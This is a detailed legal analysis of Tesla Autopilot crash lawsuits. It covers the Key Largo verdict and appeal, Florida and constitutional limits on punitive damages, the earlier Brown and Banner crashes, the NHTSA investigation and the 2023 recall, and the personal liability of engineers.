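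Tesla does not have to pay McGee's $86.43 million share of the $129 million in compensation, even though it could easily do so. In some states, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault, a rule known as joint and several liability, but Florida largely abolished that rule in 2006. Florida juries can also assign fault to someone who is not a defendant, as this one did with McGee. A California court would probably have reached the same result, because California keeps joint liability only for economic losses such as medical bills, and Tesla described this award as purely noneconomic.

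The division of fault therefore spared Tesla most of the compensatory damages, but punitive damages make up 82 per cent of what it owes. According to Tesla, the victims' lawyers told jurors in closing that the company was worth roughly $77 billion, or $33.7 million for each day since the crash. The jury's $200 million punitive award equals about six days at that rate. Tesla objected that the argument invited jurors to punish it for being rich. The US Supreme Court has held that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award, but it has not ruled that wealth is irrelevant.

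### The February 2026 ruling and the appeal

In August 2025 Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused all three requests in a decision published on 20 February 2026. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

On liability, Tesla still argues that the car met the standards of 2019, that its warnings were sufficient and that McGee alone caused the crash. An appeals court considers only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, which makes a full reversal difficult on questions such as how much Autopilot contributed to McGee's inattention. The court owes much less deference to Bloom on points of law, and none to the jury on whether the punitive award is unconstitutionally large.

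Tesla has also objected to evidence about Musk's predictions, other crashes, and its handling of the data from McGee's car. The objection to the data evidence may be the most promising. Tesla says Bloom eventually ruled that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, because what the company did after the crash could not have injured anyone. But the jury had already heard the evidence, and the victims' lawyers then argued in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla attached a transcript of a Bloomberg podcast in which Mary Cummings, one of the victims' experts, said she thought jurors had awarded punitive damages because of a data "cover up". She was not on the jury and was only guessing, but it is awkward for the victims that their own witness saw the award as punishment for something the judge had excluded as a basis for it. Tesla would also have to show that the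 evidence probably affected the outcome, and the jury heard plenty of other evidence against the company.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, the three states the Eleventh Circuit covers, asked the court for judgment in Tesla's favour or a new trial, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or at least limit them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. They argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made similar requests.

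The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that campaigns for free enterprise, addressed only the punitive damages, arguing that a company should not face them when somebody else was mostly to blame. The percentages do not support that argument. Tesla's 33 per cent share means that the jury blamed it half as much as McGee, but does not show how badly the company behaved. Tesla's conduct could still be outrageous even if McGee's was worse. The foundation is right, though, that a strict liability verdict cannot justify punishment without further proof of misconduct.

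The two sides also disagree about *Tesla v. Banner*, the Florida appeals decision that rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Federal judges applying Florida law normally follow state appeals decisions unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned what the family could plead. The foundation replied that the family sought punitive damages only after gathering its evidence, so the appeals court had a full record. That weakens Bloom's distinction, but the Key Largo record may still contain stronger evidence against Tesla.

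The victims respond that Autopilot led drivers into the kind of recklessness Tesla now blames on McGee, and that the punitive award is within the legal limit. After Bloom's ruling, their lawyer Adam Boumel said Tesla had put Autopilot on the roads "before it was ready and before it was safe", according to Insurance Journal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and no argument or decision had been reported by early December.

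### Florida's cap on punitive damages

Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant entitled thereto". The statute does not specify whether that means the victims' whole loss or only the defendant's share. If it means the whole $129 million, the cap is $387 million, well above the $200 million award. Counting only Tesla's $42.57 million share would lower the cap to $127.71 million and cut the award by $72.29 million. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Bloom used the larger base.

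Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla was relying on a pre-trial agreement to cap the award at three times compensatory damages. The court papers describe a narrower agreement, in which the victims gave up any attempt to prove that Florida's higher cap applied. That cap, generally four times compensatory damages, is for companies that knowingly do something dangerous purely for unreasonable profit. The agreement settled the multiplier but left open which compensatory figure it multiplies. If that figure were Tesla's share, even the higher cap would allow only $170.28 million.

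Tesla's reading fits the statute's wording better. Under Bloom's judgment, the victims are "entitled" to 33 per cent of their losses from Tesla. Nobody has to pay the other 67 per cent under that judgment, so it is odd to say that a court awarded it to them. The business groups added the example of a company that was 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss. It would owe $10,000 in compensation, but with the larger base it could face $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times as much. Such cases must be very rare, since few companies that behave badly enough for punitive damages will receive only 1 per cent of the fault. But the example shows how weakly the larger base ties the punishment to the defendant's part in the harm.

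The argument for the larger base is a respectable theory of punishment, but it does not fit the statute well, because the statute ties the cap to what claimants are awarded rather than to the harm they suffered. The argument is that comparative fault divides only the duty to pay compensation. If Tesla's conduct was a legal cause of the crash, it was a cause of the whole loss, and the size of that loss is a reasonable measure of how serious the conduct was. On this view, McGee's carelessness is a good reason to reduce the compensation Tesla pays, but a poor reason to reduce its punishment.

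Both sides have had to address *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court rejected a $16 million punitive award as excessive. The jury had found $300,000 in losses and held the tobacco company 50 per cent responsible, and the court compared the punitive award with the company's $150,000 share. The Washington Legal Foundation said this effectively settled the question in Tesla's favour, but Tesla acknowledged in its own motion that *Coates* had not expressly decided how the cap works. Using the full losses instead would have made no practical difference in that case, because the award was 53 times the full losses and 107 times the company's share. *Coates* helps Tesla, but the Eleventh Circuit could still disagree or ask the Florida Supreme Court for an answer.

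### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution separately limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) and *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a grossly excessive award takes a defendant's property without due process of law. Courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

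Courts apply no fixed limit to the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In *State Farm* the court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would survive, and that when compensation is already substantial, an equal amount might be the most the Constitution allows. Tesla argues for that one-to-one limit, which would reduce the punitive damages to $42.57 million. The current punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, but only about 1.6 times the full $129 million.

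The victims have a better argument for the larger base under the Supreme Court's test than under the Florida statute, because the test refers to the harm the plaintiff suffered. But the federal appeals court in *Clark v. Chrysler* (2006) used only the defendant's share, reasoning that the full figure would punish Chrysler for someone else's fault. In a 2020 tobacco case, the Eleventh Circuit assumed that the defendant's share was the right figure, without deciding the point.

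The Washington Legal Foundation also relied on *Exxon v. Baker* (2008), which arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and treated a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages as a fair upper limit. The foundation pointed out that the Supreme Court had drawn the ratio from punitive awards of all kinds. *Exxon* is useful guidance, but the Court was making a rule for maritime law, where judges have more freedom to choose a number than when they apply the Constitution to a state's law. The Eleventh Circuit is therefore still free to allow a higher ratio.

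Tesla compared the award with the maximum civil penalty of $21,000 per vehicle under the federal vehicle safety law and found the award more than 9,500 times larger. The business groups mentioned the same law's $105 million maximum for a related series of violations, and the award is less than twice that amount. Neither maximum closely fits a case about a death. Tesla prefers the per-vehicle figure because a court may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. But a design defect affects every car that shares the design, so a company would have reason to consider the larger penalty too when planning the design.

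Tesla also wants total compensation reduced to $69 million before fault is divided. It would cut Leon's figure to the $30 million her lawyers requested and Angulo's from $70 million to $15 million. Tesla cited two old Florida cases in which people with severe injuries received $13.5 million and $8 million in today's dollars. Angulo has cognitive impairment, chronic pain and post-traumatic stress disorder, and Tesla noted that he can still walk and drive. The jury's figure for him looks high, as it exceeded his lawyers' request by $16 million, but two old cases are weak support for cutting it by almost four-fifths. Limiting Leon and Angulo to what their lawyers requested would leave $108 million in total losses, of which Tesla would owe $35.64 million.

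The main possible outcomes, if Tesla remains liable for 33 per cent, are:

| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
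| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| Tesla's lower compensation, with equal punitive damages | $22.77 million | $22.77 million | $45.54 million |

The second outcome seems the most likely reduction because the court could reach it by interpreting one sentence of a statute, without rejecting the jury's view of the evidence.

### The trials Tesla won

Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023. Justine Hsu was driving her Model S on Autopilot in Los Angeles in 2019 when it struck a kerb, and the airbag injured her face and broke her jaw. She blamed both Autopilot and the airbag, and sought more than $3 million. Tesla replied that she had used Autopilot on a city street despite its warnings. In April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself.

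The second trial, *Molander v. Tesla*, concerned Micah Lee, who died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. His two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were badly hurt. The survivors and Lee's estate claimed that Autopilot suddenly steered the car off the road. Tesla said Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023, after deliberating for several days, the jury found no manufacturing defect by a vote of nine to three, although Marquette Law School wrote that jurors had "no trouble" clearing Tesla.

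The legal theories may explain Tesla's loss in Florida better than the fact that Benavides and Angulo were innocent bystanders. Their innocence probably helped, but the passengers in *Molander* were just as blameless, and they lost. The *Molander* jury had to decide whether something had gone wrong with one car, and the evidence that Autopilot was on was disputed. The Key Largo plaintiffs relied on design and warnings, and nobody disputed that McGee had been using Autopilot. They could argue that Tesla's design was wrong even if the software had worked as intended. They also had the recovered crash data showing that the car had detected the Tahoe.

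### Settlements

Most cases never reach a jury. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused to settle the Key Largo case for $60 million. Leaving aside legal costs and the effect on other lawsuits, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla thought it had less than about a one-in-four chance of losing $243 million. If it expected to owe compensation but no punitive damages, $60 million would have seemed too much even if it was certain to lose. So the refusal may reflect confidence about punitive damages more than about liability. Tesla may also have to pay the claimant's legal fees, because Florida can require this of a defendant that rejects an offer and then faces a judgment at least 25 per cent higher.

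Tesla has settled other prominent cases:

- **Walter Huang.** An Apple engineer, he died in 2018 when his Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Federal investigators found that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. Tesla settled with his family in April 2024, as the trial was about to begin, and asked the court to keep the amount secret.
- **Johna Story.** A Model Y using Full Self-Driving struck and killed Story, 71, in Arizona in 2023 as she directed traffic around an earlier crash in blinding sun. Hers was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case had recently settled on undisclosed terms when Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) appeared on 1 July.
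- **Giovanni Mendoza.** His car's data showed that he had switched Autopilot on about 12 minutes before he hit the fire truck. Tesla settled in September 2026 after the judge had cleared the way for a jury trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

A settlement is not an admission of fault, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the amount. A company may pay a small sum to avoid legal costs or a very large one to avoid a damaging trial. California's pure comparative fault rule gives even a weak case some value. If a jury put 80 per cent of the fault on a driver like Huang and valued his family's loss at $50 million, Tesla would owe $10 million. It would owe nothing in a state that bars recovery when the driver's share of fault passes a threshold. Tesla therefore had a reason to settle with Huang's and Mendoza's families even if it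 expected to prove the drivers mostly at fault.

Settlements also make trials unrepresentative of claims as a whole. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the two sides usually settle when they agree about who would win, so trials are mostly close cases. If so, the share of trials a company wins is a poor measure of how many claims against it are sound. A company facing many similar lawsuits may skew the results further by settling its most dangerous cases and trying the ones it expects to win. Tesla's two victories in 2023 are consistent with that strategy, as is its decision to fight the Key Largo case, since the driver had admitted everything.

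The verdict shows that a jury can blame the driver for most of a crash and still hold the carmaker responsible for a design he misused. Tesla's 33 per cent is a single figure covering both design and warnings, so nobody can tell whether the jurors cared most about the missing geofence, the steering-wheel sensor or the failure to brake. Other juries do not have to follow the verdict. A ruling from the Eleventh Circuit would have more influence, though Florida's courts could still interpret Florida law differently.

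The verdict has probably changed what cases are worth in negotiation. Before August 2025, a lawyer suing Tesla over an Autopilot death could point only to trials the company had won. Tesla settled the Maldonado case and another California lawsuit within weeks of losing in Miami. The timing suggests the verdict made Tesla more willing to pay, but both cases were close to trial, when companies often settle anyway. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla paid more than it had offered before.

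## What changes when the same kind of crash happens again?

After a first crash, a carmaker may be able to say that it did not foresee the danger. That is much harder after a second crash of the same kind. If the company could have prevented the second crash, a jury may order it to pay punitive damages as well as compensation. Courts disagree about how much warning is enough to justify punitive damages. In 2025, two courts applied the same Florida standard to Tesla's conduct before two crashes eight weeks apart, and only one allowed the victims to seek them. Repeated misuse also increases a driver's responsibility without reducing the company's.

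### Two deaths under crossing trucks

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown, 40, was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car went under the trailer without braking, and the impact sheared off the roof and killed him. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that Brown had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and that the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. He received seven visual warnings and six chimes. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic, and it never detected the truck.

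Jeremy Banner, 50, died in almost the same way on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign without stopping and pulled out across the highway. Banner's Model 3 hit the trailer and passed underneath it, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

| | Brown, 2016 | Banner, 2019 |
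|---|---|---|
| Speed (limit) | 74 mph (65 mph) | 69 mph (55 mph) |
| Autopilot on before impact | About six minutes without a break | About ten seconds |
| Braking | None | None |
| Probable cause | The truck driver failed to yield, and Brown was inattentive because he relied too much on automation | The same, for Banner |
| Contributing factors | A design that let Brown disengage for long periods and use Autopilot against Tesla's guidance | A design that let Banner disengage, Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked, and NHTSA's failure to find a way of checking such limits |

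The NTSB judged the two drivers in much the same way, but after the second death it criticised Tesla more directly and also criticised the regulator. Brown ignored the road for long enough that stricter alerts might have helped him, but Banner had switched Autopilot on so recently that an alert about his hands would probably have come too late. Keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic would have stopped both men from using it where they crashed, although either could still have crashed while driving without it.

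### How Tesla and NHTSA answered the warnings

In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their Level 2 features to the conditions they had designed them for, and find better ways to detect and alert a disengaged driver. The board also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify the restrictions. Board member Christopher Hart added that Tesla's written guidance was ambiguous. The manual told owners to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads", and the road where Brown died was arguably a highway.

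Tesla had already changed the software in September 2016, less than five months after Brown's death. The update shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel and, after three alerts, disabled Autosteer for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. But above 45 mph, a driver could still go without touching the wheel for two minutes before the first alert, or three minutes when following another vehicle. Autosteer also still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

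The other five carmakers told the NTSB what they would do, but Tesla never officially responded, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. In October 2021, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to Musk that four years had passed. She also objected that Tesla was giving customers Full Self-Driving Beta without first fixing the shortcomings the board had found (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

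Tesla's failure to reply to the recommendations looks bad, but the five companies that did reply may have done little more to limit where drivers could use their systems. By Tesla's count, the only model with driver assistance that had geofencing in 2019 was the Cadillac CT6. Its maker, General Motors, was not among the six companies that received the recommendations, so if that count is right, none of the five that replied had adopted geofencing by then.

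NHTSA was also slow to act. It had opened an investigation of 43,781 cars in June 2016, after Brown's death, and closed it the following January (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). It found no defect in Tesla's crash-avoidance systems. None of the carmakers it asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year.

In June 2020, NHTSA (2020) told the NTSB that verifying limits on use would be complex, expensive and potentially impractical, because conditions such as weather, lighting and road type were too varied and companies could change their systems through updates. NHTSA asked the NTSB to close the recommendation and said it saw no grounds for a defect investigation of Autopilot, but it opened one 14 months later.

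Tesla's argument in the Key Largo case that NHTSA had rejected the NTSB's recommendations is only partly right. In its letter, NHTSA declined to develop a test for limits on where such systems work, but that does not mean carmakers should omit the limits. The letter also came more than a year after McGee's crash, so Tesla could not have relied on it when deciding where his Autopilot would work. The 2017 finding of no defect is better evidence for Tesla because it came before both 2019 crashes.

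### What a first crash does in law

A company has notice of a danger when it knows, or has enough information that it should know, about the danger. A victim suing in negligence can use an earlier crash to show that a reasonable company would have taken precautions. In strict liability she does not have to prove notice, but the earlier crash still helps her show that the company could foresee how people would misuse the product. In *Jones v. Otis Elevator* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit held that similar accidents may also be relevant to the size of a danger and the defendant's ability to correct it.

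The earlier accident must have happened in substantially similar conditions. Otherwise a jury might blame a company for crashes that have little in common except the company involved. Brown's and Banner's crashes easily meet this requirement. McGee's is harder to compare with Brown's, because he hit a parked vehicle beyond the end of a road.

How closely McGee's crash on Card Sound Road resembles Brown's depends on how one describes the danger. If the danger was that Autopilot could not detect trucks crossing its path, Tesla could have learned little from Brown's death about the risk of a crash like McGee's. But if the danger was that inattentive drivers were using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, Brown's death was a close precedent. The NTSB described the danger this second way in 2017, before McGee's crash, which makes that description more convincing than one a lawyer produced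 afterward.

Federal law bars anyone from using an NTSB accident report in a damages suit arising from a matter the report mentions. Banner's estate therefore could not put the board's conclusions about his death before a jury. The restriction is less of an obstacle when a later victim uses a report on someone else's crash to show that the company had notice, as the Key Largo plaintiffs did with the report on Brown.

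A company also needs notice early enough to act on it. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Judge Bloom dated the NTSB's recommendation to 2016, but the board adopted it on 12 September 2017. The error matters little, since Tesla still had more than 17 months before Banner died and 19 months before McGee's crash in Key Largo. Banner died only eight weeks before McGee's crash, which probably left Tesla too little time to develop and test a new safeguard in response to his death.

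### Florida's standard for punishment

Notice of earlier, similar crashes does not by itself justify punitive damages. At trial, a Florida claimant must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for compensation. Under the state's statute, intentional misconduct means going ahead with conduct despite knowing that it is wrong and will very probably cause injury. Gross negligence means conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for other people's lives or safety.

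Florida's courts apply this strictly to carmakers. *Chrysler v. Wolmer* (1986) concerned a woman who died when another car hit hers from behind and the fuel tank exploded. The Florida Supreme Court rejected a $3 million punitive award because ordinary gross negligence was not enough. Chrysler had to have shown "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter" in designing and marketing the car. A company can meet that standard without being charged with a crime.

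Two years later, a Florida appeals court remarked that the Supreme Court seemed to have "all but eliminated" punitive damages in product cases. *Florida Courts of Appeal Scrutinizing Punitive Damages Claims* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, says plaintiffs still often ask for them by repeating their ordinary allegations and adding that the company knew of the danger. Courts are right to require more, because a large carmaker will know of some danger in almost every product it sells.

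### Why two courts disagreed in 2025

Banner's estate first persuaded a Palm Beach County judge to let it seek punitive damages. The judge relied on Tesla's failure to address the known danger of crossing traffic or to confine Autopilot to limited-access highways, and on its use of steering-wheel force instead of a camera to monitor drivers. The estate had also identified eight similar Autopilot crashes.

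A state appeals court reversed that decision on 26 February 2025. Its opinion in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025) adopted the definition of culpable negligence in Florida's standard jury instruction on manslaughter. The question was whether Tesla knew, or reasonably should have known, that Autopilot was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. The three judges found no evidence of this. They noted that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse and that the features met industry and regulatory standards.

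Four months later, Bloom quoted the same manslaughter standard but reached the opposite result, relying on the NTSB's warning, Tesla's ability to restrict Autopilot and Tesla's public statements. She noted that some of those statements arguably suggested Tesla had solved the problems behind the earlier crash.

Bloom distinguished *Banner* partly because it concerned what the family could plead, a distinction Tesla's supporters reject. She also wrote that the record in *Banner* appeared to contain no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other makers could avoid it, or that Tesla could fix it. That exaggerates the difference between the cases. Banner's estate had also cited warnings from the NTSB and NHTSA, and its expert, Mary Cummings, later testified for the Key Largo plaintiffs. She had listed as many as 20 ways in which Tesla caused Banner's death.

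The courts focused on different omissions. The appeals court refused to hold Tesla responsible for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist". This is a good answer to the complaint that Autopilot did not brake for crossing trucks, because NHTSA had found that other makers' systems were not designed to do so either. It is weaker against the complaint that Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, since the Cadillac's geofencing existed before Banner died and Tesla's own cars already adjusted their permitted speed to the type of road. Bloom focused on that restriction, so her reasoning is more convincing on this point.

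The claim that Tesla had not advertised the technology is doubtful even for braking. In September 2016, as Tesla was updating Autopilot after Brown's death, Musk said the radar would let the car brake for large objects it could not identify, such as "a truck crossing the road". The *Banner* opinion does not discuss that statement. If the estate had put it before the court, the judges should have explained why it did not count as advertising.

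But the appeals court had a serious point about likelihood. Customers had driven a billion miles on Autopilot by late 2018, with only a handful of known deaths, so the chance that any one trip would kill someone was tiny. Across a fleet, though, a rare failure will almost certainly kill someone eventually. Neither court explained whether "likely" refers to a single trip or to the fleet. Likelihood across the fleet cannot be enough by itself, since that standard would expose nearly every carmaker to punishment. A better test is whether the company left a specific, known danger in place when it had a cheap and effective way to reduce it. The evidence for restricting where Autopilot can be used is stronger on the known danger than on the effectiveness of the fix, because nobody knows how many deaths a restriction would have prevented.

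### Whether meeting industry standards rules out punishment

The Washington Legal Foundation argued in the Key Largo appeal that a company cannot face punitive damages if it followed industry standards. It cited a 1986 Florida Supreme Court decision that overturned a punitive award against a manufacturer that had complied with industry guidelines. Compliance is better evidence against punitive damages than against ordinary liability, because even if the whole industry is too careless, a company that does what its competitors do is less likely to be consciously indifferent to safety.

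But compliance is not a complete defence. In one of the foundation's own examples, a case about a ladder, compliance was evidence against punitive damages but might not settle the question alone. Under federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard also does not exempt a company from liability at common law.

The standards also matter, because SAE's scale doesn't say how well a Level 2 system must monitor the driver. In its 2020 letter, NHTSA wrote that SAE committees were still looking at driver monitoring, and no federal minimum covered it. Tesla could therefore comply with every American standard without doing much about the danger the NTSB had identified. In 2017, European regulators were already preparing a stricter rule that required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and deactivation after a minute, far sooner than Tesla's 2016 update did.

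NHTSA compared Autopilot with rival systems in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) and called Tesla "an industry outlier". It found that Tesla combined weak checks on the driver with a system that worked in many conditions. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver corrected it, while the rival systems NHTSA tested resumed lane centring automatically. This undermines the claim that Tesla did what everyone else did, but NHTSA made the comparison years after the 2019 crashes, and the market had changed by then.

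The foundation also argues that a company that tries to reduce a danger is not indifferent to it. In *Wolmer*, the court gave Chrysler credit for testing and modifying its car. Tesla deserves similar credit for tightening its alerts after Brown died. Those changes make it hard to say the company did nothing, but they do not explain why Tesla let drivers decide which roads to use the feature on. A jury should be able to consider both facts, and compliance with industry standards should count in Tesla's favour without ending the case.

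### The investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA opened its second Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after 12 crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. Krisher reported that those crashes killed one person and injured at least 17. Investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to 30 August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) set aside 489 of 956 Tesla crashes, mostly because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211 crashes, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In 145, it left the road after losing grip, and in 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident.

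NHTSA counted 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. All were in the first group. In one, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a truck turning across a rural highway. The 956 crashes reviewed included 29 fatal ones, so the agency linked fewer than half of the fatal crashes to the problem it was investigating. The count excludes Brown's death because the review started with crashes in 2018.

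The data on how long drivers could see the hazard are more useful than the totals. Investigators could measure this in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. McGee had a clear view for about 11 seconds, so that crash would belong with those 19. These times are strong evidence that many drivers were not watching, but they don't measure how often Autopilot crashes happen. Tesla mostly receives crash data when an air bag or similar device deploys, and air bags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police.

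On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. It disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024). Its official defect report nevertheless stated that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall consisted of a software update with five main changes, which NHTSA listed in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

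| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers switched off Autosteer without noticing | An optional setting that also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls on those roads |
| Drivers disengaged as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
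| Alerts were hard to notice | Larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in some models |

Tesla's recall update still let drivers use Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for, so the company had not fully adopted the NTSB's 2017 recommendation.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and the same day began an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury or death, according to *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Nine were frontal crashes, six involved loss of grip and five followed accidental steering overrides.

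Twenty crashes in over four months do not prove that the recall failed. In the last year of its earlier review, NHTSA had found about 17 crashes a month of the same three types. The two rates are not really comparable, because the new count was preliminary and covered only cars that already had the update, so the lower rate does not prove an improvement either. NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drove on Autopilot with and without the update, and it asked Tesla for those figures.

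The agency had better reasons to doubt the design of the remedy. Owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the new cruise-control setting themselves, and could turn it off, even while driving. When the cabin camera was covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" Tesla had done much analysis showing that the changes would improve safety.

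By July 2025 Tesla had updated 98.6 per cent of the recalled cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). That shows only that the software reached the cars. The inquiry had no known outcome as of early December 2026. Tesla has since stopped offering Autopilot on new cars, but the outcome still matters for about two million cars on the road.

### When a jury may hear about later fixes

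Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, a defect or culpable conduct. Florida's state courts have a similar rule.

The rule applies only to changes made after the injury in the case. The Key Largo plaintiffs could therefore have used Tesla's 2016 update, which came before McGee's crash, to show that the company knew about inattentive drivers. But the 2023 recall came after both 2019 crashes, so the plaintiffs in those cases needed an exception to use it. A court may admit a later fix to contradict a witness, for example. Another exception allows a later fix as proof that a precaution was feasible, but it would have helped the Key Largo plaintiffs little because Tesla's expert had already accepted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to its intended roads.

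Some courts also admit evidence of fixes that a regulator forced on a company, because the rule against such evidence exists to encourage voluntary repairs. Tesla's recall is hard to classify because Tesla filed it without a formal order, but only after two months of meetings with NHTSA about findings Tesla disputed. When Bloom allowed punitive damages, she avoided the question by leaving the recall out of her reasoning.

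Someone hurt in a later Autopilot crash has a considerable advantage over earlier plaintiffs. The recall would predate her injury, so Rule 407 would not keep it out, and she could cite Tesla's own defect report as evidence of notice. Tesla could use the same recall to show that it had tried to solve the problem. NHTSA's doubts about the remedy would then matter most, because a company has less excuse for leaving its first fix unchanged once it knows the fix is not working.

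### When the same driver keeps doing it

McGee also had notice of the risk. His car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, often less than ten minutes after the previous lockout, and one more chime would have locked him out again when he crashed. With that history, he could not plausibly claim, as a driver who looks away once might, that he didn't realise how inattentive he had become. The lockouts are very strong evidence for a prosecutor trying to prove that he consciously disregarded a risk.

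McGee may also have learned from the lockouts that he could ignore them safely, because each one over those three months ended without a crash. Tesla had data from its whole fleet and the NTSB's account of a similar pattern that ended in Brown's death. It therefore had more reason than McGee to take his lockouts seriously, but this does not excuse him, because he needed no statistics to know that he should watch the road.

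Tesla had introduced lockouts after Brown's death, but McGee's record shows that they worked poorly on him. Tesla's computers recorded his misuse, yet the company did not significantly restrict his access or give him more training. It would be unfair to assume from the log that any employee knew about the misuse. But the car already counted McGee's strikeouts and withdrew Autopilot automatically, so Tesla could have programmed it to withdraw the feature for longer each time without anyone reading the log.

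McGee's record does not support Cummings's view that the recall's one-week suspension would "probably" have prevented the crash by keeping Autopilot off that day. He had a strikeout about every four days. At that rate, a week's suspension after every three strikeouts would have kept Autopilot off about 37 per cent of the time, and after every five, about 26 per cent. The crash would therefore more likely than not have fallen on a day when he could still use Autopilot, unless the threat of suspension had made him more careful. Moore's proposal of a week's suspension after every strikeout would have worked much better against a driver like McGee.

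The driver's record made both him and Tesla more blameworthy, but a jury's percentages cannot show this because they must add up to 100. If a driver's tenth lockout makes his conduct and the company's failure to respond worse to a similar degree, their shares of the fault stay about the same. The record can therefore support both assigning the driver a large share of fault and punishing the company.

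## Can engineers and executives be held personally responsible?

Engineers and executives can be personally liable for a death involving a driver-assistance feature. But as of early December 2026, no court in any country had been publicly reported to have convicted an engineer or executive over such a death, or ordered one to pay damages. Families gain little by suing individuals when the company can pay, and prosecutors would have to prove what a particular person knew and did. The most instructive case involved a more automated car, an Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors obtained a conviction against the employee in the driver's seat, but charged neither Uber nor anyone who had designed or managed the tests.

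### Why families sue the company

An employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. A family suing a carmaker for negligence therefore doesn't have to identify the engineer who made the mistake. Strict product liability doesn't apply to most employees, because it covers businesses that make or sell products, and salaried engineers do neither on their own behalf.

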